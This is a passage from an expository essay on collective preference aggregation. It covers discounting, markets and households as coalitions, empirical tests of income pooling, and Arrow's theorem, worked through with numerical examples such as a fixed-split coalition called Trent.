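The objection is strong for a planner, who can see that the bet lowers total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour. It is weaker for a coalition that needs its members' consent, since each member expects to win. But the loser may be tempted to break the deal afterwards, as with a coin toss.

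### Members who discount the future differently

Members who agree about every fact can still need weights that change over time if some are more patient than others. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a benefit for each year of waiting. Suppose two friends have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and enough money for one party. They can hold it in two years, when it would be worth 10 to each of them, or save for another year and hold one worth 13 to each.

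With equal weights today, the earlier party scores 10 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 10.6 and the later one scores 13 × (0.729 + 0.125) = 11.1, so they plan to wait. Two years later, they compare the options again. If they reset to equal weights, a party now scores 20 and a party next year scores 13 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 18.2, so they abandon the plan, although neither friend's preferences have changed. To keep to the plan, they must weight the patient friend's utility against the impatient friend's at 0.81 to 0.25, the ratio that two years of discounting produced in the original calculation.

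Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the problem also arises when utilities are combined in ways other than addition. In their model, all members evaluate the same stream of consumption, each with a constant discount factor and a smooth, increasing utility function. The group also has a smooth utility function, and prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. Jackson and Yariv call the group time consistent if its ranking of two streams stays the same when both start a period later, and doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical. They prove that a time-consistent group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator.

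The proof starts from a 1960 theorem by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a group of this kind must have a single constant discount factor. Suppose the two friends chose 0.7, halfway between their own factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Someone offers them a change worth 48 more to each this year, 140 less next year and 100 more the year after. The impatient friend gains 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, and the patient one gains 48 − 126 + 81 = 3. But at 0.7 the change is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the group refuses an offer that both friends want. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an offer whenever the group's factor differs from every member's.

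A group that adds its members' utilities is more patient about distant choices than near ones, because the impatient members' stakes shrink faster. The friends with equal weights discount by 0.7 between this year and the next, but by about 0.81 between the second year and the third. If a large group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum divides a benefit t years away by 1 + t. This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula economists often use for individuals who favour the present.

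In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition combines two separate requirements, that postponing two options equally never changes their ranking and that the group ranks future streams the same way whatever the date. A group can meet neither requirement and still be time consistent in the ordinary sense that a plan it considers best today remains best tomorrow. For a weighted sum, this requires each member's weight to be proportional to their starting weight times their discount factor raised to the number of years elapsed. They show that this is the same as keeping constant weights on each member's utility over the whole period, counted from the first day.

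After ten years, the patient friend's weight is more than 350 times the impatient friend's. Millner and Heal's example of twin sisters who inherit a fortune at 60 makes this inequality seem more reasonable. A planner gives each sister half. Ten years later, the impatient Ada has spent most of her share and the patient Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who then made the weights equal again would split the remaining money equally, taking some from Bertha because Ada had already spent hers. If Bertha expected this, she would have good reason to spend faster.

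Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose payments for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. In one version, tokens of three colours represented three dates, and each recipient's exchange rates for the colours represented a discount factor. Nobody had to wait, so these choices show how people rank more distant options, but not whether they would change a plan when its date arrived.

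### Whether beliefs or patience could justify the fixed split

Letting the weights change doesn't justify Trent's fixed split over the two market days. To match the prices, an apple would need half the weight of a berry on the first day and twice the weight on the second. Both members knew the prices in advance, so differences in belief can't explain the shift. A difference in patience could explain it if the apple lover were more patient, but patience moves the weights in only one direction, so it couldn't reverse them if the prices swapped back on a third day.

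Disagreement about uncertain prices could justify an equal split in a special case. Suppose the coalition will shop once with $2, and one fruit will cost $1 and the other $2. Each member thinks it two thirds likely that their own fruit will be the expensive one. Under an equal split, each expects ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔ of a fruit. If they buy only the cheap fruit, each expects ⅓ × 2 = ⅔, so they no longer gain by merging. The equal split is now undominated, but so is every other way of spending the money. The members' pessimism would have to match each price ratio exactly to justify the split at other prices too. Trent's agreement also doesn't depend on what his members expect.

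Trent can forget the past when he shops, but the coalition that bets on the weather has to remember every day on which its members' forecasts differed. Its utility function is still far more restricted than one an observer builds from a complete history, because the starting weights and the members' forecasts determine in advance how every later event will change the weights. To test this, an observer needs forecasts recorded before the weather was known. Without them, a settled bet looks the same as a change in bargaining power, which also happens in couples.

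## Markets and households as coalitions

A market has no charter or shared budget, but outsiders can still make offers to its members and record which offers at least one member accepts. John Wentworth and Nate Soares, both AI safety researchers, debated whether a single utility function could explain such a record. Wentworth thought it could not, and Soares disagreed. The debate later changed Wentworth's mind about committees, and Soares wrote it up as a dialogue with examples of his own.

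### Peppers and mushrooms

In the main example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. For p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m, and Bob's is log₁₀₀ p + log₁₀ m. Since log₁₀₀ x is half of log₁₀ x, Alice ranks baskets by p²m and Bob by pm². Alice therefore keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers, and Bob keeps one third. If a mushroom costs three peppers, Alice holds six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob holds one and a half.

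An outsider now offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Suppose Alice has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, while Bob has only a handful of each, so the decision is hers. The trade would raise p²m by an eighth, and she accepts. Suppose instead that Bob has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Alice has the handful. The trade would lower pm² by a quarter, and he refuses. Mushrooms cost three peppers in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the answer from the price. (Soares's own figures contain a slip in calculus that gives Alice Bob's ratio of peppers to mushrooms and Bob hers. The figures here correct it.)

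The two markets contain different totals, so a function of totals might still explain the difference. It couldn't if two markets with the same totals made different choices. Suppose a market contains 6 peppers and 2 mushrooms and is offered 3 peppers for 1 mushroom. If Alice owns practically everything, accepting raises p²m from 72 to 81, so the market moves to 9 peppers and 1 mushroom. If Bob owns practically everything, accepting would lower pm² from 24 to 9, so the market refuses. The market's preference between the same two totals therefore reverses depending on who owns the goods.

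Soares replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. Nobody had claimed that a group of traders must have preferences over totals. The natural candidate for the group's preferences is a ranking of assignments, which specify how much of each good each person has. Giving Alice 3 peppers and taking a mushroom from her produces a different assignment from doing the same to Bob. This distinction isn't ad hoc, because Alice and Bob each care which of them gets the peppers, and an observer can record who owns what before anyone makes an offer.

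Wentworth answered that the market still wouldn't behave like a single agent. For example, suppose one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. Nobody can money-pump this market, but Alice and Bob miss the gain from accepting both offers, which would give Alice 2 more peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

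According to Soares, sensible traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Wentworth pointed out that this requires side payments at something other than the market price. Soares thought traders would fight to establish such payments, and added that people who can plan ahead sometimes don't need them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the next offer is equally likely to give Alice $1,000,000 and cost Bob $1, or to give Bob $1,000,000 and cost Alice $1. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

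Wentworth also asked how the two could agree on a ranking when their utilities have no common scale. Soares conceded that the members need to know more than their utility functions, such as what each considers fair. He suggested the point halfway between each party's best and worst deals, which doesn't depend on the scales.

Actual markets often lack the means to arrange side payments. One reader compared the problem to a villager in medieval France trying to send ten dollars to a villager in China, which would require every intermediary to find their own part of the exchange worthwhile. Wentworth made a similar point about the body, where the pancreas and the thalamus cannot negotiate a side trade of energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems work this way, but his claim was about participants clever enough to notice a guaranteed gain and determined enough to take it.

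### Weights that come from wealth

In the textbook model of a competitive market, everyone takes prices as given and trades until nobody wants to trade any more. The result is undominated, so if no one's utility has increasing returns, it maximises some weighted sum of utilities. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that each person's weight in this sum is 1 divided by the utility they would get from one more dollar. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's utility, so rich people tend to have larger weights.

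If we rescale Alice's utility to ⅔ log p + ⅓ log m and Bob's to ⅓ log p + ⅔ log m, each one's weight is proportional to their wealth. Suppose Alice comes to market with 6 peppers and Bob with 2 mushrooms. In equilibrium a mushroom costs 3 peppers, so Alice and Bob are equally rich and have equal weights. Alice goes home with 4 peppers and two thirds of a mushroom.

Suppose one of Bob's mushrooms had belonged to Alice from the start. A mushroom then costs only 2 peppers. Alice's goods are worth 8 peppers and Bob's are worth 2, so the weights are 4 to 1, and Alice ends up with 5⅓ peppers and 1⅓ mushrooms. The market wastes nothing in either case, and its members and total goods are the same, but it maximises a different weighted sum because Alice, not Bob, owned that mushroom at the start.

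Economists often call the maximiser of such a sum a representative agent. According to *Lecture 0*, a set of macroeconomics slides, a representative agent exists when markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every event, but redistributing wealth can still change what the economy as a whole does. The slides also call complete markets unrealistic.

Wealth-based weights also explain why an economy can violate the independence axiom. A footnote in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* gives the reason and credits it to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose Alice is terrified of floods and spends half her wealth preparing for one. If the flood never comes, she is poorer than if there had been no risk, so her preferences have less influence on what the economy produces. The economy's output without a flood therefore depends on how likely the flood was, just as the couple's choice between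 Atlanta and Boston depended on how likely the California job was.

### When totals are enough

A representative consumer is an imaginary shopper whose purchases always equal the group's total purchases. An observer could predict them from prices and the group's total income alone. In 1953, W. M. Gorman showed that such a shopper exists for every possible distribution of income exactly when each extra dollar is spent the same way no matter who receives it. In Gorman's terms, everyone's Engel curves, which show how purchases of each good change with income, must be straight and parallel.

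Alice and Bob fail this condition because she spends two thirds of an extra dollar on peppers and he spends one third. The fruit lovers fail it too, because each spends every extra dollar on a different fruit. Suppose they each spend their own wages, which total $9. On the first day, apples cost $1 and berries cost $2. The apple lover has $1 and the berry lover has $8, so they buy 1 apple and 4 berries. On the second day, the prices are swapped and so are the wages, so they buy 4 apples and 1 berry. Each shopper is consistent, but together they buy the same fruit as the earlier buyer with $9, whose choices reversed when the prices swapped.

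Gorman's condition is strict because it must hold for every distribution of income. If Alice always had the same share s of the market's wealth, the market would always spend a fraction (1 + s)/3 of that wealth on peppers, and a Cobb–Douglas function of the totals would fit its choices. Trent with an empty cupboard is a similar case, because his members' shares of the money never change.

Many economic models don't start from a demand function at all. They assume one agent with a certain attitude to risk, say, and hope that this agent can stand in for a varied population. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, examined when that hope is justified. They let V(x, a) be the utility of an amount x to a person of type a, where the type could be a degree of caution or patience. For private goods, they require that the representative's utility from the average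 amount equal the average of everyone's utilities:

V(λx + (1 − λ)y, r) = λV(x, a) + (1 − λ)V(y, b)

Here people of type a are a fraction λ of the population and get x each, people of type b get y each, and r is the representative's type. The equation must hold for all x and y.

If V is smooth, a slight increase in x raises the left side by λ times the representative's marginal utility and the right side by λ times type a's marginal utility, so the two marginal utilities must be equal. The same reasoning for y makes the representative's marginal utility equal to type b's. Type a's marginal utility at x must therefore equal type b's at y. Since x and y can vary separately, both marginal utilities must be constant, which means that everyone's utility is a straight line with the same slope. Jackson and Yariv prove this without assuming smoothness, for any number of people and goods.

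The condition is weaker when everybody shares the same outcome, such as a park, but it still excludes most of the utility functions economists use. Suppose two people have constant relative risk aversion, which means that each is as cautious about gambling a tenth of a large fortune as a tenth of a small one. One has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If they share a reward of size 1 and their utilities are added with equal weight, the sum has a coefficient of 0.5. For a reward of 100 the coefficient falls to about 0.24, so the sum can't be the utility function of a single person with constant relative risk aversion.

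These two people do have a combined utility function, the sum of their own, though it belongs to a different family from theirs. For private goods, Jackson and Yariv's condition must hold for every division of the goods, including bad ones. A much weaker condition is enough for a group that always divides its goods to maximise the same weighted sum of its members' utilities. Such a group has a utility function over its total goods, because the value of any totals is the highest weighted sum the group can get by dividing them. In 1956 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that families might work this way.

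### One purse or two

Samuelson's family agrees on how much each member's welfare counts, and keeps dividing its income accordingly. Gary Becker later reached a similar result by assuming that a dominant member's preferences determine the family's choices. Economists call either kind of family a unitary household. Its purchases maximise one fixed utility function, so they depend on the family's total income and not on who receives it. If the government moves a benefit from the father to the mother, the family should buy exactly what it bought before, a prediction known as income pooling.

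In the 1980s Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the collective model, which assumes only that a household never chooses an option when another would make one spouse better off without making the other worse off. The household then maximises μ times the wife's utility plus 1 − μ times the husband's, where μ may depend on prices, on total income and on who receives it. The model allows for Nash bargaining but doesn't require it. Suppose a couple has $100 a week, each spouse's utility is the logarithm of what the couple spends on them, and μ is 0.4. The couple spends $40 on her and $60 on him. If part of the $100 is a benefit, and paying it to her instead of him raises μ to 0.5, they spend $50 on each.

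A household with Trent's fixed split belongs to neither model, and a couple who keep separate purses are different again:

| Household | Does it matter who receives income? | Can it waste money? | Do past purchases affect how spouses divide new money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unitary | No | No | Usually |
| Collective | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Fixed split | No | Yes, when prices change between dates | No |
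| Separate purses | Yes | Yes, for instance on things they share | No |

### Paying the mother

Between 1977 and 1979 the British government phased out a tax allowance for children, which had typically gone to fathers, and replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources*, used the change as a natural experiment. Comparisons between richer and poorer wives are hard to interpret because a wife's earnings depend on decisions the couple have made together, whereas this change in income came from government policy. In Family Expenditure Survey data, Lundberg and colleagues found strong evidence that families shifted their spending towards women's and children's clothing, relative to men's, when the policy changed.

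All families with children were eligible, so there was no comparable group of parents unaffected by the reform. Julie Hotchkiss (2005) added childless families as a control and found that the change in spending on women's clothing relative to men's was no longer statistically significant. Jennifer Ward-Batts (2008) looked at more kinds of spending and found that after the reform, families spent more of their income on toys, pocket money and restaurant meals and less on men's tobacco. Couples without children showed no similar shifts. The clothing result on its own is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests, but the wider pattern is still evidence against pooling.

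A second British reform allows a better comparison. Until April 2003, the tax credit for low-paid families usually arrived in the father's wage packet. The government then split it in two. For many families the larger part was the Child Tax Credit, which went to whichever parent the couple named as the children's main carer. By October 2003, 87 per cent of these payments to couples went to the woman. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, compared families in which the man's take-home pay was in the bottom quarter with families in the middle half, who received little or no credit. If prices and fashions affected both groups in the same proportion, any difference in how their spending changed should come from the reform.

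The poorer families began to spend more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling and on maintenance payments, which Fisher takes to be mostly for the man's children from an earlier relationship. The largest effects were on things the whole family used. In Fisher (2014), an earlier version of the study, spending on the home rose and spending on holidays fell. Fisher suggests that a man who thinks the relationship may end would rather have a holiday now than a better kitchen he may not get to use. Broad categories of spending showed no effect, and anyone who tests many separate items will find some differences by chance. But Fisher also tested for effects of imaginary reforms at other dates and found no significant ones.

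Both reforms changed the name of the money as well as who received it, and parents may feel that something called a child benefit should be spent on children. That could explain the toys, but it is a poor explanation for the women's clothing or the holidays.

If the findings are right, they rule out a household that pools its income and then maximises one fixed function. They also count against Trent's fixed split as a model of these families, because a couple who always spent set shares of their joint income on each spouse would not have changed their spending when the payee changed. The collective model fits the evidence, but so do separate purses, and the earlier version of Fisher's study interprets the results as bargaining between spouses who don't fully cooperate.

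### Couples and singles in Canada

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the collective model more directly. If the price of tea rises by a cent and a shopper receives just enough money to compensate her, her purchases of coffee may change. If she maximises a fixed utility function, a compensated one-cent rise in the price of coffee must change her purchases of tea by the same amount. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry.

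A couple under the collective model can violate symmetry, because a price change may also alter the balance of power between them. If a higher coffee price strengthens the wife's position, the couple will buy more of everything she likes. But this effect operates entirely through a single number, the weight μ, so the departures from symmetry must follow one pattern across all goods. The matrix of compensated price effects must be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Testing for this pattern requires data on at least five goods, because with fewer the arithmetic of a budget guarantees it.

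Using surveys of Canadian spending, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling for couples, but could not reject the conditions that follow from the collective model.

The comparison with singles makes this persuasive. If the survey were inaccurate, or if people in general were too muddled to maximise anything, singles should have failed as well. The result therefore rules out a fixed utility function for couples in particular. It is weaker evidence that couples waste nothing, because an inefficient couple can also fit the pattern, and it isn't clear how often such a test would detect one.

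### Families that leave money on the table

Studies of what families buy in France and Mexico have also favoured efficiency, but studies of what families produce have given it less support. In rural Burkina Faso, husbands and wives often farm separate plots. Christopher Udry found in the 1990s that, other things being equal, families put significantly less work and other inputs into the women's plots than into the men's. Each extra hour or bag of manure usually adds less to a harvest than the one before, so these families could have moved some inputs from the husband's plot to the wife's, grown more in total and shared the extra crop. Research on farming in Cameroon in 1983 had already found that households were not efficient.

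The problem of the two fields also arises in rich countries. Many American employers add money to what a worker saves for retirement. If a woman's employer adds a dollar for every dollar she saves and her partner's employer adds fifty cents, the couple gain $50 by moving $100 of their saving from her partner's account to hers. Using data on more than a million Americans, Taha Choukhmane, Lucas Goodman and Cormac O'Dea reported in 2025 that couples commonly fail to make such moves. A survey suggested that some couples did this by mistake and others deliberately, especially where trust and commitment were weak.

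These results contradict both models, since a unitary household wouldn't turn down free money either. They also fit Richard Ngo's explanation of why spouses keep some power for themselves. A husband who isn't sure the marriage will last may prefer a smaller sum in his own name to a larger one in his wife's. Waste is easier to detect in these cases than in household spending, because anyone can compare two harvests or two employers' contributions, but only the couple know whether they would both have preferred fewer shirts and more cinema tickets. That may be why studies of spending have found more support for efficiency.

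### What a test of holdings would need

None of these studies directly tests the premise that matters most for Trent, which is that what the members already own does not affect how they divide new money. The British reforms redirected a stream of income, and the Canadian surveys recorded responses to prices. Trent would pass all the spending tests because he spends the same amount on apples whichever member brought in the dollar, and when he starts with nothing he maximises a Cobb–Douglas function, so his purchases are symmetric.

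A direct test would give one spouse a stock of goods and leave prices, incomes and everything else unchanged. Suppose a wife inherits many clothes that fit her but that she can't sell. A couple who care about totals, with diminishing returns, would probably spend more of next month's money on the husband. A couple with a fixed split would give each spouse the same share as before, although the wife might now spend hers on books. She would buy less clothing in both cases, so an economist could tell the two couples apart only by adding up everything spent on each spouse.

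## Arrow's theorem and the missing group ranking

When two people vote, every disagreement ends in a tie. A third voter makes majorities possible, and majorities can contradict one another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a house, can afford a crate of one fruit, and rank the fruits like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Apples | Berries | Cherries |
| Bob | Berries | Cherries | Apples |
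| Carol | Cherries | Apples | Berries |

Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose apples over berries. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose berries over cherries. Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose cherries over apples. Each housemate has a consistent ranking, but the house's choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox and published it in 1785.

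### Five conditions that clash

Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any other way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings the members might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
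- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of members. With two options, a majority vote meets them all. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options, unlike Nash's axiom of the same name, which concerns the removal of options while preferences stay the same.

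*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) proves the theorem for strict rankings, and three fruits are enough to show the main step. Suppose the group ranks apples first, berries second and cherries third, but no member has exactly that ranking. Every member then disagrees with the group about apples and berries, about berries and cherries, or about both. All of them could come to prefer cherries to apples without changing their minds on either of those pairs. Those who disagree only about apples and berries would rank berries, cherries, apples. Those who disagree only about berries and cherries would rank cherries, apples, berries. The rest already rank cherries, berries, apples.

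Independence requires the group to keep apples above berries and berries above cherries, so by transitivity it still ranks apples above cherries. But every member now prefers cherries to apples, so the group's ranking violates weak Pareto. The group's ranking must therefore always match some member's exactly.

The group must also copy the same member every time. Suppose the group consists only of Alice and Bob, and it once ranked apples above berries when Alice did and Bob didn't. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree that way, as they do in the table. Only Alice's ranking there has apples above berries, so the group must copy all of it, including apples above cherries, where Bob disagrees too. Repeating this step with other rankings shows that the group must follow Alice on every pair.

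Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves that any rule meeting the other four must, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through all the options. No fruit can then rank above all the others, as a fourth fruit could if only three were in the cycle.

### How the fixed split differs

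Arrow's theorem is about rules that must be chosen before anyone knows the members' preferences. The fruit lovers' preferences are known and never change, so the independence condition, which compares the group's rankings under different sets of preferences, has no effect here. Any function that rises with both totals, such as a + b or ab, then meets Arrow's other requirements. Arrow wrote that if people care only about their own consumption, the rule needs to handle only preferences of that kind. His theorem therefore doesn't prevent Trent's coalition from having a combined utility function, and many such functions exist, but the coalition doesn't maximise any of them.

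The economist Ian Little objected to Arrow in 1952 that if tastes change, the new group ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Accepting this objection means giving up Arrow's independence condition, and the theorem doesn't hold without it. The objection wouldn't help Trent, whose reversals happen while his members' tastes stay the same.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't follow from Trent's reversals, because the failure of one agreement between two agents can't show that every possible rule fails. In both cases, though, a ranking of the available outcomes isn't enough to determine what the group chooses. Trent's purchase also depends on what he already holds, and the housemates' choice depends on which pair they vote on first.

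### Whether a group should have a ranking at all

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected that Arrow demanded of groups a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), a blog post by a former colleague of Buchanan's, quotes his remark that voting and the market rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility". The post adds that Arrow proved the will of the people does not exist. This overstates the theorem, which rules out a general method for finding a group ranking under Arrow's conditions. A particular group may still have many suitable rankings, as the fruit lovers do.

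Buchanan developed the objection in a 1962 book with Gordon Tullock. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, the title under which Econlib provides the chapter, treats a group decision as the result of applying an agreed rule to the members' separate choices. Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to expect these results to have any order, or to think that order would be desirable. They allow that a social scientist could assign goals to a group and call its actions rational when they serve those goals. But this helps only if the members widely share the goals and accept some way of settling conflicts between them.

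On this view, Trent's reversals are not a defect, because two agents agreed on a rule and followed it. I think this is a fair answer to anyone who objects only that the coalition has no ranking.

Arrow's theorem doesn't refute the objection that the fixed split wastes fruit when prices change, because each member can raise that objection using only their own ranking.

Buchanan and Tullock's remedy for such losses is exchange. A member can trade a vote on one decision for a vote on another, so people may agree on a series of decisions when they couldn't agree on any single one. The apple lover makes a similar trade by borrowing the berry lover's dollar on the day apples are cheap. But if the members keep trading until nothing is left to gain, their overall plan is undominated. Provided they agree on the odds and can toss coins, the plan then maximises some weighted sum of their utilities,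 even if nobody wanted the group to have a ranking.

### The path to a choice

Arrow first defended the ranking as part of what rational choice means. After Buchanan's criticism, he argued instead, in the 1963 second edition of his book, that a transitive ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to it. The housemates have no such ranking, so whoever sets the order of their votes can choose the fruit. If they vote on apples and berries first and then put the winner against cherries, they get cherries. If they start with berries and cherries, they get apples, and if they start with apples and cherries, they get berries.

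Arrow raised the idea of path independence, and Plott (1973) developed it in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. A group can divide a menu into smaller ones, choose from each, and then choose again among the winners. Its choice is path independent if the result is the same however it divides the menu.

This is a weaker requirement than having a ranking, because it requires strict preferences to be transitive but not ties. The couple who choose like Schenone's traveller satisfy it. They reject a destination only when both prefer another, so they accept Amsterdam or Korea from the full list. If they split the list into two overlapping groups, they accept only Amsterdam from Amsterdam and Brussels, but accept either option from Brussels and Korea. Choosing again from the three remaining destinations, they still accept Amsterdam or Korea. Their choice is path independent, though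 no utility function fits it.

The weaker requirement doesn't solve Arrow's problem for large groups. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict preferences must be transitive and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, every rule creates an oligarchy. The group strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can veto any strict group preference that opposes their own. In a coalition of two, either one member dictates or each has a veto. Mutual vetoes are natural for two people sharing a pizza, but in a large society they could block almost everything.

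### Dividing one budget into stages

The fixed split is path independent in one sense. At constant prices, the number and size of the instalments Trent spends his money in don't change how much of each fruit he ends up with, even though he has no ranking of totals. Suppose he has $10 and both fruits cost $1 each. If he spends it all at once, he gets five of each. If he spends $4 in the morning and $6 in the afternoon, he buys two of each and then three of each, which also makes five.

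Trent still fails Plott's test if the options are totals. With $4 and no fruit, he chooses (2, 2). The totals he can reach by spending everything fall into two overlapping menus, those with at least two apples and those with at least two berries. He would face exactly the first menu if he had two apples and $2, and he would choose (3, 1) from it. He would choose (1, 3) from the second. Although (2, 2) is on both menus, he chooses it from neither, so it cannot be the result of a final choice between (3, 1) and (1, 3).

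The apple lover could exploit this by quietly spending $2 of the $4 on apples before the two divide the money. If those apples count as existing holdings when they divide the remaining $2, the coalition ends up with three apples and one berry. The agreement protects the berry lover only if it covers every dollar from the moment the coalition receives it.

Changing prices make the size of the instalments matter. Suppose apples cost $1 and berries $2 on Monday, the prices swap on Tuesday, and Trent has $4 to spend over the two days:

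| Spent on Monday | Spent on Tuesday | Apples | Berries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | $0 | 2 | 1 |
| $3 | $1 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| $2 | $2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $0 | $4 | 1 | 2 |

The apple lover wants to shop on Monday and the berry lover on Tuesday. Agreeing on shares doesn't settle which day to shop, so whoever chooses the day has the same kind of power as the housemate who sets the order of votes. The members could avoid the quarrel by each keeping half the money and choosing when to spend it. Each would then buy on the day their own fruit was cheap, which is the undominated plan in the earlier example of the two market days.

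If Trent must spend $2 each day, he gets 1.5 of each fruit whichever is cheap first. But a coalition that maximises the product of its totals one day at a time ends up with twice as much of whichever fruit is cheap second as of the other. This qualifies Arrow's reason for wanting a ranking, because when a choice now affects what will be available later, a ranking makes the result independent of the path only if the group also looks ahead.

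### The assumption about menus

Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow also assumed, without saying so, that the group ranks all conceivable options once and then applies that ranking to every menu. They call this condition menu independence, meaning that removing some options never changes how the group ranks the rest. Trent violates it, as his choices between (2, 2) and (3, 1) showed.

The two kinds of independence are easy to confuse. Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the death changes the menu and needn't change the voters' preferences. Peitler and Schlag separate the two conditions by stating Arrow's as the requirement that the group's ranking of the options on a menu must not depend on what members think of options outside it.

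They consider both conditions too strict. They argue against menu independence with Sen's example of the guest and the last apple, and against Arrow's independence with an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option. To see how little the extra toy matters to them, the planner has to know how they would rank options that aren't on the menu, such as dying themselves.

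Peitler and Schlag keep three requirements. The group's preferences on each menu must obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group must respect unanimity and ignore which member holds which preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group then maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities on each menu. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag consider options that are each best for one member and worst for everyone else. An impartial group must be indifferent between these options, so it must give equal weight to each member's utility range from worst to best.

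What counts as a member's range depends on which condition they relax. In both cases the relaxed condition still applies to options that every member finds exactly as good as some lottery over the rest, though not necessarily the same lottery. Given enough conceivable options (eight are enough for two members), they prove two theorems:

- If the group keeps Arrow's independence and relaxes menu independence, it adds utilities that run from 0 for each member's worst option on the menu to 1 for the best.
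- If it keeps menu independence and relaxes Arrow's, it adds utilities that run from 0 to 1 over all conceivable options, whether or not they are on the menu.

### What each sum gives up

Scaling utilities to each menu means the group no longer has a single ranking. On a menu of two options, every member who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the sum just counts votes. The housemates' cycle therefore returns, and the four children get their extra toy. With all three fruits on the menu, strength of preference matters again. Suppose Alice gives her second choice 0.8, while Bob and Carol give theirs 0.5. Berries then score 1.8, and apples and cherries 1.5 each, so the house buys berries. If the shop runs out of cherries, apples beat berries by two votes to one, reversing their order.

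Relaxing menu independence helps only because Peitler and Schlag state Arrow's independence condition in terms of whole menus. Sen showed in 1993 that, even without menu independence, the impossibility still holds if the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how members rank those two.

Scaling utilities to all conceivable options gives the group one utility function for every menu. If losing a toy lowers a child's utility by a thousandth of the range between the best and worst conceivable outcomes, the cure scores nearly 5 and the extra toy scores 4. However, preferences about unavailable options now affect the choice. In a three-option example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one agent's utilities are 1, 0 and 0, and the other's are 1/3, 1 and 0, so the first option wins by 4/3 to 1. If the first agent's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, that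 option wins by 3/2 to 4/3, although neither agent has changed their ranking of the first two options.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) weakens Arrow's independence condition, keeping it only for changes in preferences about redundant options. An option is redundant if every member is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options. Peitler and Schlag show that this weaker condition would not be enough for their own theorem.

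Giving everyone's utility the same range can change practical conclusions. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30 if the law requires a single price. The single price raises total consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, from $71,250 to $82,500. But the students' surplus falls from 25 per cent of its maximum to about 6 per cent, while the adults' rises from 25 per cent to about 33 per cent. If there are as many students as adults, the sum of these shares is higher with separate prices.

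Arrow thought it made "no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Scaling each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes the sum definite, but it treats a member whose worst option would be mildly disappointing the same as one whose worst option would be ruinous.

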